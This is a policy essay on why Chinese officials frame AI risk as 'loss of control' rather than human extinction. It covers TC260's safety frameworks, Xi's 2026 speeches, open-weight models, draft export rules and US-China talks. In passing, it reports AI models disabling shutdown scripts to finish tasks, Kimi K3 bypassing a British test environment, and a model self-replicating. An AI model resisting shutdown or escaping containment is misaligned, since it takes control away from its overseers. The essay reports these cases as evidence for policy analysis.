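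The wording of the IDAIS statements did reach CnAISDA. The initiative it presented in Paris called for governments to track the most advanced AI and be able to curb dangerous models, much as the Beijing signatories had. Its English text called for "early warning thresholds" for systems that "may pose catastrophic or existential risks to humans". The Chinese version keeps both kinds of risk (灾难性或生存性风险) but calls only for early warning, without thresholds. Several institutions under the Chinese state had thus put their names to a document about existential risk. But Yao and Xue were prominent in both groups, so the resemblance mainly shows that they kept making the same argument.

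Officials sometimes use the scientists' phrases with a different meaning. In July 2024 Xue led the drafting of a paper in which several Chinese institutions called AI *safety* a global public good, and the Venice signatories adopted this phrase two months later. The scientists wanted countries to share protection from the technology. In Shanghai in 2026, according to Alvin Wang Graylin in the same collection as Triolo, Xi emphasised AI *itself* as a public good. He was offering to share the technology.

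The framework's acknowledgements do not show who proposed the passage on loss of control either. Besides Alibaba and Huawei, Sheehan and Singer mention leading laboratories, universities and technical bodies close to the government in the second edition's list, but do not name them. Tsinghua, CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory would fit that description, but this does not confirm that any of them took part. Even if one did, it may not have proposed the passage.

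### Incidents and foreign models

Officials may instead have been responding to events. Sheehan and Singer link the changes in the 2025 framework to the spread of open models and the arrival of reasoning models. Geopolitechs also mentions AI agents, and says academic debates about AI governance seem to have limited influence on policy.

Events explain some of the timing well. The Politburo held its AI session three months after DeepSeek released R1, a Chinese model good enough to alarm American investors. By then, Xi and Premier Li Qiang had also met DeepSeek's founder. The third edition of the framework came out two months after the Hugging Face attack and includes an example that resembles it.

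These events do less to explain the earliest warnings. The first edition of the framework came out before Pan and colleagues published their replication experiment and long before the Hugging Face attack, so someone must have persuaded the drafters with an argument or foreign research. Xi's January 2026 remark about technology going out of control also came before that attack, and OpenAI's role became public only after his July speech. The release of Anthropic's Mythos, which had already led Americans to argue about restricting powerful models, could have influenced the July speech but not the January remark.

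The most plausible account is that Chinese and foreign scientists described what might go wrong, and new models and incidents persuaded officials that the danger was closer. The dates fit this account but don't establish how much the Chinese scientists contributed, because officials could read the same foreign research.

Specialists who attended the 2026 World AI Conference disagreed about how far the concern had spread. Triolo called Xi's safety remarks groundbreaking and thought foreigners should now take China's safety community seriously. Graylin's contacts close to the regulators told him that in practice "safety" still meant security and control of information, and he expected proposals about loss of control to make little progress. TC260's September text suggests that his contacts underestimated the regulators' interest in loss of control, but he was right about the compulsory assessment,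 which still concentrates on content.

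## Domestic reasons for official reticence

Chinese officials may have domestic reasons for writing about control rather than extinction. They may believe they can govern AI, or they may care more about growth or political stability. Extreme risk may have seemed remote while Chinese models trailed the best American ones. Officials may also be worried but not say so in official documents. Several of these explanations could be true at once. A good explanation has to account for both the rarity of the word "extinction" and the warnings about loss of control, which have become more detailed since 2024.

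### A technology that officials expect to govern

Officials who trust laws, standards and inspections to contain AI would write mostly about those measures and see little need to discuss human extinction. According to Channel NewsAsia's version of the Reuters report on China's preparations, policymakers have generally treated AI as a powerful technology with risks that standards, regulation and state oversight can contain. Brian Tse of Concordia AI adds that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ on "how risks are framed and prioritised".

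Some writers in Party publications go further and treat AI as nothing but a tool. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), a set of essays in Hongqi Wengao, a magazine from the publisher of the Party journal Qiushi, Yang Jianlei described large models as statistical systems that predict from patterns in data. He wrote that they have no consciousness, values or moral responsibility, so they are instruments of production and not another kind of mind. He called the panic about machines replacing humans a fog that could lead to strategic misjudgement. Gu Bochong, a researcher at a cultural management association, likewise wrote in the Beijing Daily that AI only ever carries out instructions passively, in *以人驭技，坚守人工智能时代人的主体性* (November 2026).

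But a model does not need consciousness to disable its own shutdown script so it can finish a task, and TC260 had described models doing this two months before Gu's article. Gu argued more convincingly that the danger comes from systems that are already capable enough to matter and that people trust too much and constrain too little.

The milder belief, that regulators can manage the dangers, fits TC260's framework well, since the committee lists countermeasures alongside them. But this belief doesn't explain the missing word. People who are confident in regulation can still describe the worst case. China has a national emergency plan for nuclear accidents, for example, even though officials consider its reactors safe.

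Not all officials are so confident. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in September 2026 that AI had broken through the traditional framework for governing technology and that laws and ethical principles often lagged behind. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) put that admission in its subheading.

Party journals also publish people who doubt that humans will stay in charge. Tang Shiqi, dean of Peking University's School of International Studies, contributed to *作答人工智能发展的时代之问* (2026), a collection in a Jiangsu Party journal. He wrote that AI already reasons more rigorously than the best human brain, and asked whether humanity could avoid handing over its position as ruler of the world. He thought people still had an advantage in intuition, morality and feeling, but did not promise it would last. Tang is only one professor writing in a provincial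 journal, but the publication of his views shows that the Party's editors do not insist that AI is a mere tool.

*中国人工智能立法：從防風險到求適配*, a June 2026 essay on Chinese AI legislation in a Hong Kong journal, suggests a more practical motive. Its author complains that people lump together discrimination, lost privacy and the domination of humans by AI, and then demand strict rules for everything at once. The essay recommends fitting the rules to a system's abilities and task. A legislator who agreed could leave extinction out of a law without denying the danger, because the law would need provisions for particular systems.

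### Growth first, and the case of open-weight models

If officials put growth first, they will present safety as supporting development and accept some danger where restrictions would hurt industry. The growth at stake is large. Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* reports more than 600 million generative AI users, adoption by over 30% of larger manufacturers, and core industries worth more than a trillion yuan. Even Chen, the minister of state security, puts growth first. In Cowhig's English translation of his essay, *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), he calls innovation the primary driving force and security the baseline requirement.

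*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) traces the pairing of development and security to Xi's 2014 declaration that each depends on the other. The 2023 measures on generative AI give the two equal emphasis. In Webster's reading, the government knows these goals can conflict but insists on both.

Open-weight models make it difficult for officials to discuss extinction risk. When a company releases a model's weights, factories and start-ups in China and abroad can adapt the model without paying for its training. People's Daily's *China advances global AI governance in a comprehensive manner* (2026) claims that Chinese open models have been downloaded more than 10 billion times and celebrates Moonshot's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 as the largest in the world. A commentary from a state broadcaster's account, which appeared in HK01's *2026世界人工智能大會｜中國AI的開放邏輯* (2026),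 presents openness as a way to share growth with developing countries and write the rules of AI with them.

In the DigiChina forum, Kendra Schaefer describes foreign dependence on open Chinese models as a once-in-a-generation opportunity, particularly since there are no cheap, open American alternatives. She also gives two reasons why observers doubted that the releases would continue. Frontier models are expensive to train, so companies have a growing incentive to keep them closed and charge for them, and more capable models are more dangerous to release.

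A developer that publishes a model loses control of it, since nobody can recall a published model. Kimi K3 bypassed a British test environment in the same month that the People's Daily praised the model. While engineers looked for the cause, Moonshot could suspend the model on its own servers but not on anyone else's.

Openness also has some safety benefits. Hugging Face investigated the July attack on its systems with GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.ai, because more tightly restricted American models had been less useful. Chinese standards also envisage security researchers testing and auditing open models, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. So an official who favours open release may still be concerned about danger. But these benefits apply to hacking and ordinary faults, not to a model that had begun to copy itself.

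Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, an article in Webster's newsletter, notes that the government has the power to restrict open releases and infers from the lack of limits that officials are probably not worried enough about the security risks to think a ban necessary. The inference is reasonable, but officials could be quite worried and still decide that the benefits of release were greater.

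In July 2026 the commerce ministry discussed with AI companies possible limits on overseas access to Chinese models and tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) named Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai among the participants. On the same day, Shen (2026) reported in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that policy analysts thought a regulatory shift might be imminent, as models such as GLM-5.2 were rapidly closing the gap with the frontier.

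Draft export rules followed in October, covering 23 AI technologies, including the weights and source code of the most powerful models. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, a commerce ministry spokesperson said the rules would help to "ensure that AI remains under human control" and cited the risk of attacks on critical infrastructure. The thresholds include two trillion parameters or a place among the world's ten best models. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) also lists a threshold of 10²⁶ floating-point operations, a measure of the computing power used in training. The rules would not cover some online services, which makes sense if control is the aim, because a company can still switch them off.

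The draft's treatment of open models does not fit that aim. It exempts open-source technology that is already public and promises easier procedures, such as automatic licences, for other open-source exports. The people the ministry says it fears could therefore still get many models by the easiest route. The draft also concerns only transfers abroad, although a model that copies itself is as dangerous on a server in China as on one elsewhere. Rebecca Arcesati had written in July that it was unclear whether the talk of restrictions came from concern about alignment or worry about leaking technology. The draft seems to reflect worry about leaks more, even though the ministry spoke of human control. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke thinks Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the flow of open models, but is not doing so.

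The desire for growth therefore explains much of what the state permits. It explains less of what officials write, since they could warn of extinction in a plan and still encourage open models, just as some Western governments have warned of grave dangers while subsidising AI. For growth to explain their reticence, officials would have to believe that the warnings themselves frighten investors and users. Yang's complaint about panic suggests that some people in the Party's publishing system believe this, but one essay does not show that the officials who draft national plans do.

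### Threats to the political order

Chen's essay appeared on 13 September 2026 in China Cyberspace, a magazine that the CAC runs. The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes* called it one of the clearest accounts so far of how China assesses the dangers of AI. He listed six risks, which 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) reproduced in Chinese:

1. Hostile forces use deepfakes, AI-written text and automated accounts to spread rumours, stir up antagonism and threaten China's political system and ideology.
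2. AI makes cyberattacks cheaper and more automatic. Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.
3. Foreign spies collect secrets with AI, while careless Chinese users enter sensitive data into foreign products. Outsiders can also take over some open-source agents remotely.
4. Countries with a lead in AI use export controls, standards and closed systems to hold others back.
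5. Opaque algorithms, poisoned data and unclear responsibility disrupt the governing of society, and the law cannot keep up.
6. AI is changing warfare, as in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran, where Chen saw it becoming a key player.

The list includes neither human extinction nor an AI system that escapes human control. People or governments do the harm in five of the six cases, including the third, in which another person takes control of the agents. In the remaining case, on the governing of society, the problems come from faulty systems and slow lawmakers.

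His remedies have the same emphasis. According to United Daily News' *陸國安部長示警AI六大威脅* (2026), he first called for the Party's overall leadership, including its control of the internet and data, and then for cooperation between departments and early warning. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* (2026) reports that he also wanted more research on chips and basic software, and regular safety guidance for companies and government departments. A warning system could in principle detect signs of an AI escaping human control, if it were designed to do so.

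If the Party puts political threats first, we would expect it to write binding rules against forbidden content before it dealt with self-replication, and the compulsory chatbot assessment shows that it did. Chen's list directly supports this explanation, and he is a powerful minister. But he runs the ministry responsible for countering foreign spies and subversion, so he would probably have put political security first whatever his colleagues thought about superintelligence. The CAC was involved in a list that omits loss of control, and it also guided the framework that TC260 published the next day, which describes loss of control and risks to human survival.

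Ranking also doesn't explain the omission, since Chen could have added a seventh risk at the bottom. A party that wants to keep political control has strong reason to fear an AI that nobody controls, because an AI that took power from people would take it from the Party too. One might therefore expect concern for the regime to produce more warnings about runaway AI, once officials found the idea believable.

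### The distance from the frontier

Xiaomeng Lu argues that official concern rose as Chinese models neared the frontier, which would explain when the idea became believable. A regulator has little use for a self-replication test while no domestic company has a model that could copy itself. Once those companies catch up, the risk comes from China's own models.

Lu's other reason for the change is the wish to reassure foreign audiences, such as the signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, especially in markets where AI adoption will affect global competition. If this were the only reason, warnings would be most explicit in front of foreigners, and officials would do little about them at home.

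At least part of the official concern is probably genuine, though the evidence is divided. Xi first applied the term "loss of control" to AI before an international audience, which could mean he wanted to impress foreigners. But he made his January remark behind closed doors, and the published summary left it out, so that remark was unlikely to be meant for them. TC260's framework also seems to be aimed mostly at Chinese readers.

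Her account does not easily explain TC260's warnings of February and September 2024, which came before DeepSeek's R1 convinced many foreigners that China was catching up. Being behind in AI should not have made anyone feel safe either, because a runaway American system would also threaten China. Chen's second risk shows that officials worry about what foreign models can do to China.

The effect of China's progress on officials is also hard to separate from that of AI progress in general. Between 2024 and 2026 Chinese models moved closer to the best American ones, but the best models everywhere became far more capable, and some of them broke out of test environments. Officials might have become just as worried even if China had stayed two years behind.

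### Set phrases and missing words

Party drafters prefer wording that a leader has already approved. If this habit explains the silence, the same phrases should recur across documents, and writers should leave out alarming terms when they summarise or explain a speech.

People's Daily's *以高水平安全护航人工智能高质量发展* (2026), a theoretical article from June, opens with Xi's instruction, first given in 2018, to assess and prevent the "potential risks" of AI. That phrase could cover anything from a biased hiring program to human extinction. Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), a commentary the state news agency published two days after the Shanghai speech, takes its title from one of Xi's headings and calls for greater awareness of risk and for safe and controllable AI.

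On the same day, Qiushi's website published *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), about keeping AI, the horse in Xi's metaphor, both fast and steady. The commentator lists biased algorithms, information bubbles, misuse of data and a widening gap in development, but leaves out loss of control, the most striking term in the speech.

The People's Daily article from August contains a small example of this process. It reports Yoshua Bengio's advice that policymakers should follow the precautionary principle as AI systems gain in reasoning and autonomy, then says his view agrees with China's belief that AI must always remain under human control. Bengio has warned of extinction for years, but the writer turned his advice into a phrase that Chinese diplomats had been using since 2023.

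Sometimes whole sentences recur. Yang wrote in June that however ingenious the algorithms and vast the computing clusters, AI remains in essence materialised labour and an extension of human intelligence. The same sentence, with a few words added about complex models, appeared in Qiushi in July under the name Wen Ping. Either one writer borrowed from the other or both used a common source. Readers can therefore infer little about what an author fears from the absence of a word in such prose.

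However, official style evidently allows strong language when the danger comes from enemies. Chen wrote about hostile forces waging "cognitive warfare" and directly threatening the political system. The habit of using agreed phrases is also a poor general explanation for silence about extinction, because it could account for any silence, including that of an official who has never considered the subject. The explanation is convincing only where a fuller text shows what a shorter one left out. Xi's January speech is such a case, but the words missing from its summary were about loss of control, not extinction.

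### Human control in the Party's theory journal

Qiushi published Wen Ping's essay *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology forever remain a tool of humans") on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi spoke in Shanghai. According to Sinocism's English translation, Wen Ping is a pen name for commentaries. The essay is the basis for Arcesati's suggestion that the Party has a wider idea of human control.

Wen first describes people who stop thinking for themselves because the algorithm predicts so well, and workers reduced to labelling data. Wen sees a deeper danger that AI will decide who gets information, resources and opportunities, while the public can neither understand nor question it. People would then become "data nodes and objects of computation" rather than the masters of technology. Wen blames a Western habit of measuring everything by efficiency, and cites Marx for the view that machines should extend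 human abilities, not dominate people.

Two hypothetical cases help show whether this is a wider idea of control or a different one. In the first, doctors at a hospital accept every recommendation from a diagnostic program until none of them can judge a difficult case alone, though they can switch the program off at any time. Wen would say they had lost control, but by the usual definition in AI safety they have not. In the second, a model disables its shutdown script to finish a calculation, while its engineers still think for themselves and want it to stop. Safety researchers would call this loss of control, but Wen treats AI throughout the essay as an extension of human intelligence and never mentions a system that works against its operators.

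Wen's concept covers only the first case, so it is better understood as overlapping with the AI safety concept than as a wider version of it. The overlap matters because Bengio, Yao and their co-authors also warned against handing too much power to AI, and the harm would be existential if people could never take that power back.

Again, only some of Wen's remedies would help in both hospital and laboratory. Wen calls for ethical review over a system's whole life, clear liability for companies, and better public understanding of AI. Technology that inspectors can trace and explain would help in both settings, but public understanding would help the doctors and not the engineers.

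Wen writes that the more powerful the technology and the more precise the algorithms, the more promptly institutional norms must keep up. Xi used almost the same construction in his speech the next day, but he called for prompt measures to guard against loss of control. Such parallel phrases are common in Chinese official prose, so the similarity does not show that the same people drafted both texts. Xi's term, "loss of control", is more specific than the one the Party's theory journal had used, so the essay is a doubtful guide to what he meant by it.

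### Which explanations fit the timing

Official warnings about loss of control became more frequent and more detailed between September 2024 and September 2026. The table compares what each explanation implies about those two years.

| Explanation | What it implies for official wording after 2024 | Fit with the timing |
|---|---|---|
| Officials think they can govern AI | More about control measures, nothing about machines that resist people | Partial: the measures multiplied, but TC260 described resistance too |
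| Growth comes first | Continued silence, as the drive for adoption intensified | Poor |
| Political threats rank higher | Continued silence, or a brief mention after political risks | Poor |
| Chinese models trailed the frontier | More concern from 2025, as the models caught up | Good for 2025 and 2026, poor for 2024 |
| Drafters prefer agreed phrases | Silence in high-level texts until a leader uses a new term | Good for Party texts, poor for TC260 |

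Growth and political order were priorities long before 2024 and still are, so they cannot by themselves explain why the official silence ended. Anyone reasoning from them in 2023 would have expected it to continue. The AI Plus programme set its adoption targets in August 2025, only weeks before TC260 warned of a sudden leap in AI's abilities. These priorities explain much better why the warnings have so little legal force.

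The narrowing gap between Chinese models and the frontier is the only one of the five explanations that would have led an observer to predict stronger warnings in 2026. It does not fully account for 2024, when TC260's experts were probably responding to foreign research and scientists' arguments rather than to Chinese models.

The drafting habit helps explain why a technical committee used the term "loss of control" 22 months before Xi applied it to AI in public. An expert framework carries little political weight, so its writers can try out words that the drafters of a Party decision would avoid. Now that Xi has used the term, those drafters can quote him. If the next major Party texts on AI still omit it, caution about wording will no longer be a good explanation for the omission, and low priority or a lack of concern will become more likely ones. No top leader is known to have used the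 word "extinction" about AI, so its absence from those texts could still reflect caution.

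## Rivalry with the United States as a reason for reticence

Chinese officials may also avoid the word "extinction" because Americans could use the risk of it to justify extreme measures, such as denying chips to China, freezing development while American companies lead, or writing global rules without China. State newspapers made a similar argument in September 2026, when the heads of American AI companies called for slower development. No Chinese official is known to have given this as a reason for leaving extinction out of a plan, so its effect on official wording is an inference.

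### From a warning to a restriction

The United States introduced its broad controls on AI chips in October 2022, before any of the open letters about extinction, and justified them by citing China's military uses of the technology and human rights abuses. An extinction argument could make the controls harder to lift, because two governments would find it much harder to bargain over a chip that one of them believed could help end humanity than over a military advantage.

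Some people who warn about AI also support the export controls. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, argued for them in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that his warnings serve the same purpose as the controls. But Amodei may sincerely hold both views, since someone who fears that competition makes companies careless may want his own side to have a large enough lead to slow down.

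If every company slowed down equally, the American companies would keep their lead, but Chinese companies could catch up if only the Americans slowed down. Donald Trump had the second case in mind when he claimed on 14 September that China would benefit from efforts to restrict AI, as ETV Bharat reported. At almost the same time, Chinese newspapers said that the slowdown was meant to hold China back.

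Whoever writes the rules can also choose limits that suit their own products. For example, an international agreement could ban companies from publishing the weights of very capable models. There are good safety reasons for such a ban, but it would hurt Moonshot and Z.ai, which publish their best models, far more than it would hurt Anthropic and OpenAI, which keep theirs closed.

Chinese diplomats, not just newspaper editors, were linking AI risk to American restrictions by May 2024, when officials from the two countries met in Geneva to discuss AI. The Americans said afterwards that they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry said its delegation had taken a stern position on American restrictions against Chinese AI.

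### The replies of 13 to 15 September 2026

The Global Times editorial, published on 13 September, called Anthropic's proposal for a slowdown a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China, according to Channel NewsAsia's version of the Reuters report. The editorial said the goal was to hold back Chinese AI with technological barriers and "regulatory monopolies". A day later, China Daily described the calls by Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. It compared the coordination they proposed to a club that drafts its membership rules before it announces the guest list.

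The quoted passages contain no evidence of a plot, and one of Altman's remarks is hard to reconcile with the accusation. ETV Bharat quotes him as saying that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

The quoted passages also do not deny that AI is dangerous. China Daily objected to China's exclusion, writing that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global". The Global Times went further and warned that shutting China out would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development". Its editors used this danger as a reason to include China, which they would hardly have done if they thought the Americans had made it up.

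These editorials do not commit the Chinese government to anything. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson who speaks for the government, was more restrained on 14 September. He said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interests. In the remarks that Reuters quoted, he did not accuse any company of a plot or make clear whether "fearmongering" referred to fear of AI or fear of China.

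On 15 September, Guo called for safeguards against loss of control while answering questions about warnings from people in the American AI industry. Jacob Coxon, who had recently left Anthropic, had said that people building advanced AI seriously believed it could kill humanity by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic scientist, put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%. Guo also said that "no single country or enterprise" could find effective solutions alone, and that the United Nations should have the main role.

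The two replies are compatible, because on the first day Guo criticised how people and governments were behaving and on the second he talked about the technology. A government can believe that AI might escape control and still think that American companies exaggerate the danger or exploit it. China takes a similar position on climate change. It accepts that the planet is warming but opposes the European Union's carbon border tax as a trade barrier.

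Most of Guo's second answer came from Xi's speech in Shanghai two months earlier, including the phrase "inherent and secondary risks" and the idea that faster progress calls for quicker safeguards. It is therefore weak evidence that the ministry had become more worried. But it shows that Chinese diplomats now have an approved answer to a question about extinction, and that the answer is about loss of control.

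Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, also noted that Beijing was warning about AI while refusing to slow it down, pointing to the essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, and the official response to the Americans.

### Concern or positioning

On the opposite reading, Chinese leaders talk about losing control of AI because it raises their standing abroad. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that China wants to build alternative institutions for governing AI. They describe how Xi promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization at the 2025 Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit and presented China as a champion of cooperation, while the United States skipped the leaders' part of the meeting.

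Xi made a similar appeal in Shanghai in July 2026, saying that AI should not be "a solo performance by any single country", as Ng and Chan (2026) reported in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*. He promised developing countries 5,000 training opportunities over five years and offered 30 countries access to a Chinese AI system for weather warnings. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group took the speech as a signal that developing countries could rely on China.

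As long as the United States opposes global regulation of AI, China can ask for global safeguards with little risk of having to follow them. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards at the White House in September while Trump resisted curbs. On 19 November, Trump told APEC leaders in Shenzhen that the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026).

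But positioning explains the offers of training better than it explains the warnings. Before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A diplomat who wanted the support of other governments would therefore talk mainly about access to AI. Warnings about loss of control are more likely to impress scientists and campaigners, who have no vote at the UN.

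Americans have other reasons to distrust what China says about AI:

- Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks, and that an American lead was the best defence.
- American politicians and companies, including Anthropic, accuse Chinese developers of illicit distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities. Beijing calls the claim "groundless".
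- Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA, for *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, that the Chinese army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act faster than its adversaries.
- In 2015 Xi and President Barack Obama promised that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking. A senior official of the National Security Agency said in 2018 that China was breaking the promise, which Beijing denied.

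Guo answered for China that it puts equal emphasis on development and security and keeps improving its laws, policies and ethical rules. That is true of the rules on chatbots, but those rules are mostly about content.

The American doubts are good reasons to want verification. They are weaker evidence of what Chinese officials believe, since a general can fear losing control of AI but fear losing a war more.

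Actions that set back China's other interests would be better evidence of how seriously officials take the risk. When Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed a British test environment in August, the news came from researchers, and Moonshot did not respond to Reuters. If Beijing itself told Washington about the next such incident, it would embarrass itself and gain little except safety. A compulsory test for self-replication that delayed a Chinese launch would also be hard to explain as diplomacy. So far there is little evidence of this kind. Officials' statements to domestic audiences suggest that at least some of them are worried, but do not show how much they would give up for safety.

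### A dialogue with two names

The two governments agreed to hold talks on AI after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first round in the United States around 20 September, as part of the regular trade consultations. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry called it the first dialogue on AI under that mechanism. The Geneva talks of 2024 were held outside it.

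Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. The White House announced the results the next day, and China's State Council published its own version on 26 September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | "Risks and benefits related to SI" | "Risks and benefits related to AI" |
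| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the State Council did not use it. Trump calls all AI "super intelligence", so a dialogue with that name could be about chatbots and deepfakes rather than the superintelligence that worries Zeng.

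Bessent was more specific about the subjects in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November. According to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command". The channel would let each side alert the other to serious incidents. However, EconoTimes pointed out in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that the governments have not explained who will staff it or what should happen after an alert. It is unclear, for example, whether or how soon Beijing would have to report an agent that escaped from a laboratory in Hangzhou and copied itself to a server in California.

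United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had set the next round for 27 November. By 4 December there were no known reports that it had taken place or been cancelled. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. If the governments count that conversation, they met their deadline, but it is a poor substitute for specialists comparing test methods.

Neither government's September text lists loss of control as a subject. The channel for incidents could cover an escaped agent, and Bessent's phrase about human judgment is close to the Chinese demand for human control. Xi also told Trump in person that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The delegations may have discussed loss of control in September, but outsiders cannot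 confirm it.

The most concrete result concerned the military. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and not to let AI take major military actions autonomously. This would extend their countries' 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons to many more decisions. But VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes the new agreement. It would also restrict only what commanders choose to delegate to AI, so it would not cover a system that escaped control and acted without their permission.

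China had new reason for suspicion that same week. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. So Bessent's department both leads the talks on AI risk and helps design the restrictions. A Chinese negotiator who described the weaknesses of Chinese models to him might wonder whether that information would shape the next rule. China's commerce ministry said on 19 November that it "firmly opposes" the recent American measures, according to Global Times' *China, US maintain trade communication at all levels*, but Xi still met Trump that day.

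### How much rivalry explains

Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed another statement with Western colleagues in April 2026, and Xue and Zeng spoke at an event on existential risk in Washington the same month. If Chinese leaders regarded extinction warnings in themselves as an American weapon, they would have good reason to stop Chinese scientists from signing them. The authorities evidently do not consider the subject too dangerous to discuss with Americans, though they may find such contacts useful because they commit nobody to anything.

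The scientists and the American executives also offered China different things. In London, the scientists asked the United States and China to coordinate, which would give Beijing a part in writing the rules. China Daily complained that the executives' plan would give Beijing no such part. An official could therefore welcome the first proposal and reject the second without being inconsistent. But some of the scientists' demands would worry the same official. The Beijing statement of 2024 suggested that countries with weak rules might lose access to foreign markets for their AI, a restriction the United States could use against China.

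Rivalry explains less well why China's domestic plans do not mention human extinction. The AI Plus opinions were written for ministries and provinces, probably without American readers in mind. Rivalry also did not stop TC260 from mentioning risks to human survival in the framework it published on 14 September, the day Guo complained of fearmongering.

Avoiding the word "extinction" also gives China little protection from the restrictions it already faces. Trump dismisses the warnings about AI, and Bessent defends the chip controls by pointing to cyberattacks and the American lead. The word could matter more if American politics changed. In November, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence. An American government that adopted such a ban would want to stop China from building superintelligence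 too, and a Chinese text that accepted the risk of extinction would strengthen the American case.

This may help to explain why Chinese diplomats prefer to talk about loss of control. Each government can guard against that at home with its own tests and standards, while a threat to everyone's survival can lead to demands for limits that foreigners can inspect. But at Bletchley Park in 2023, a year after the first broad US chip controls, China endorsed a warning of "catastrophic" harm. Britain had invited China to the summit and given it a say in the text, which China Daily accused the American companies of failing to do.
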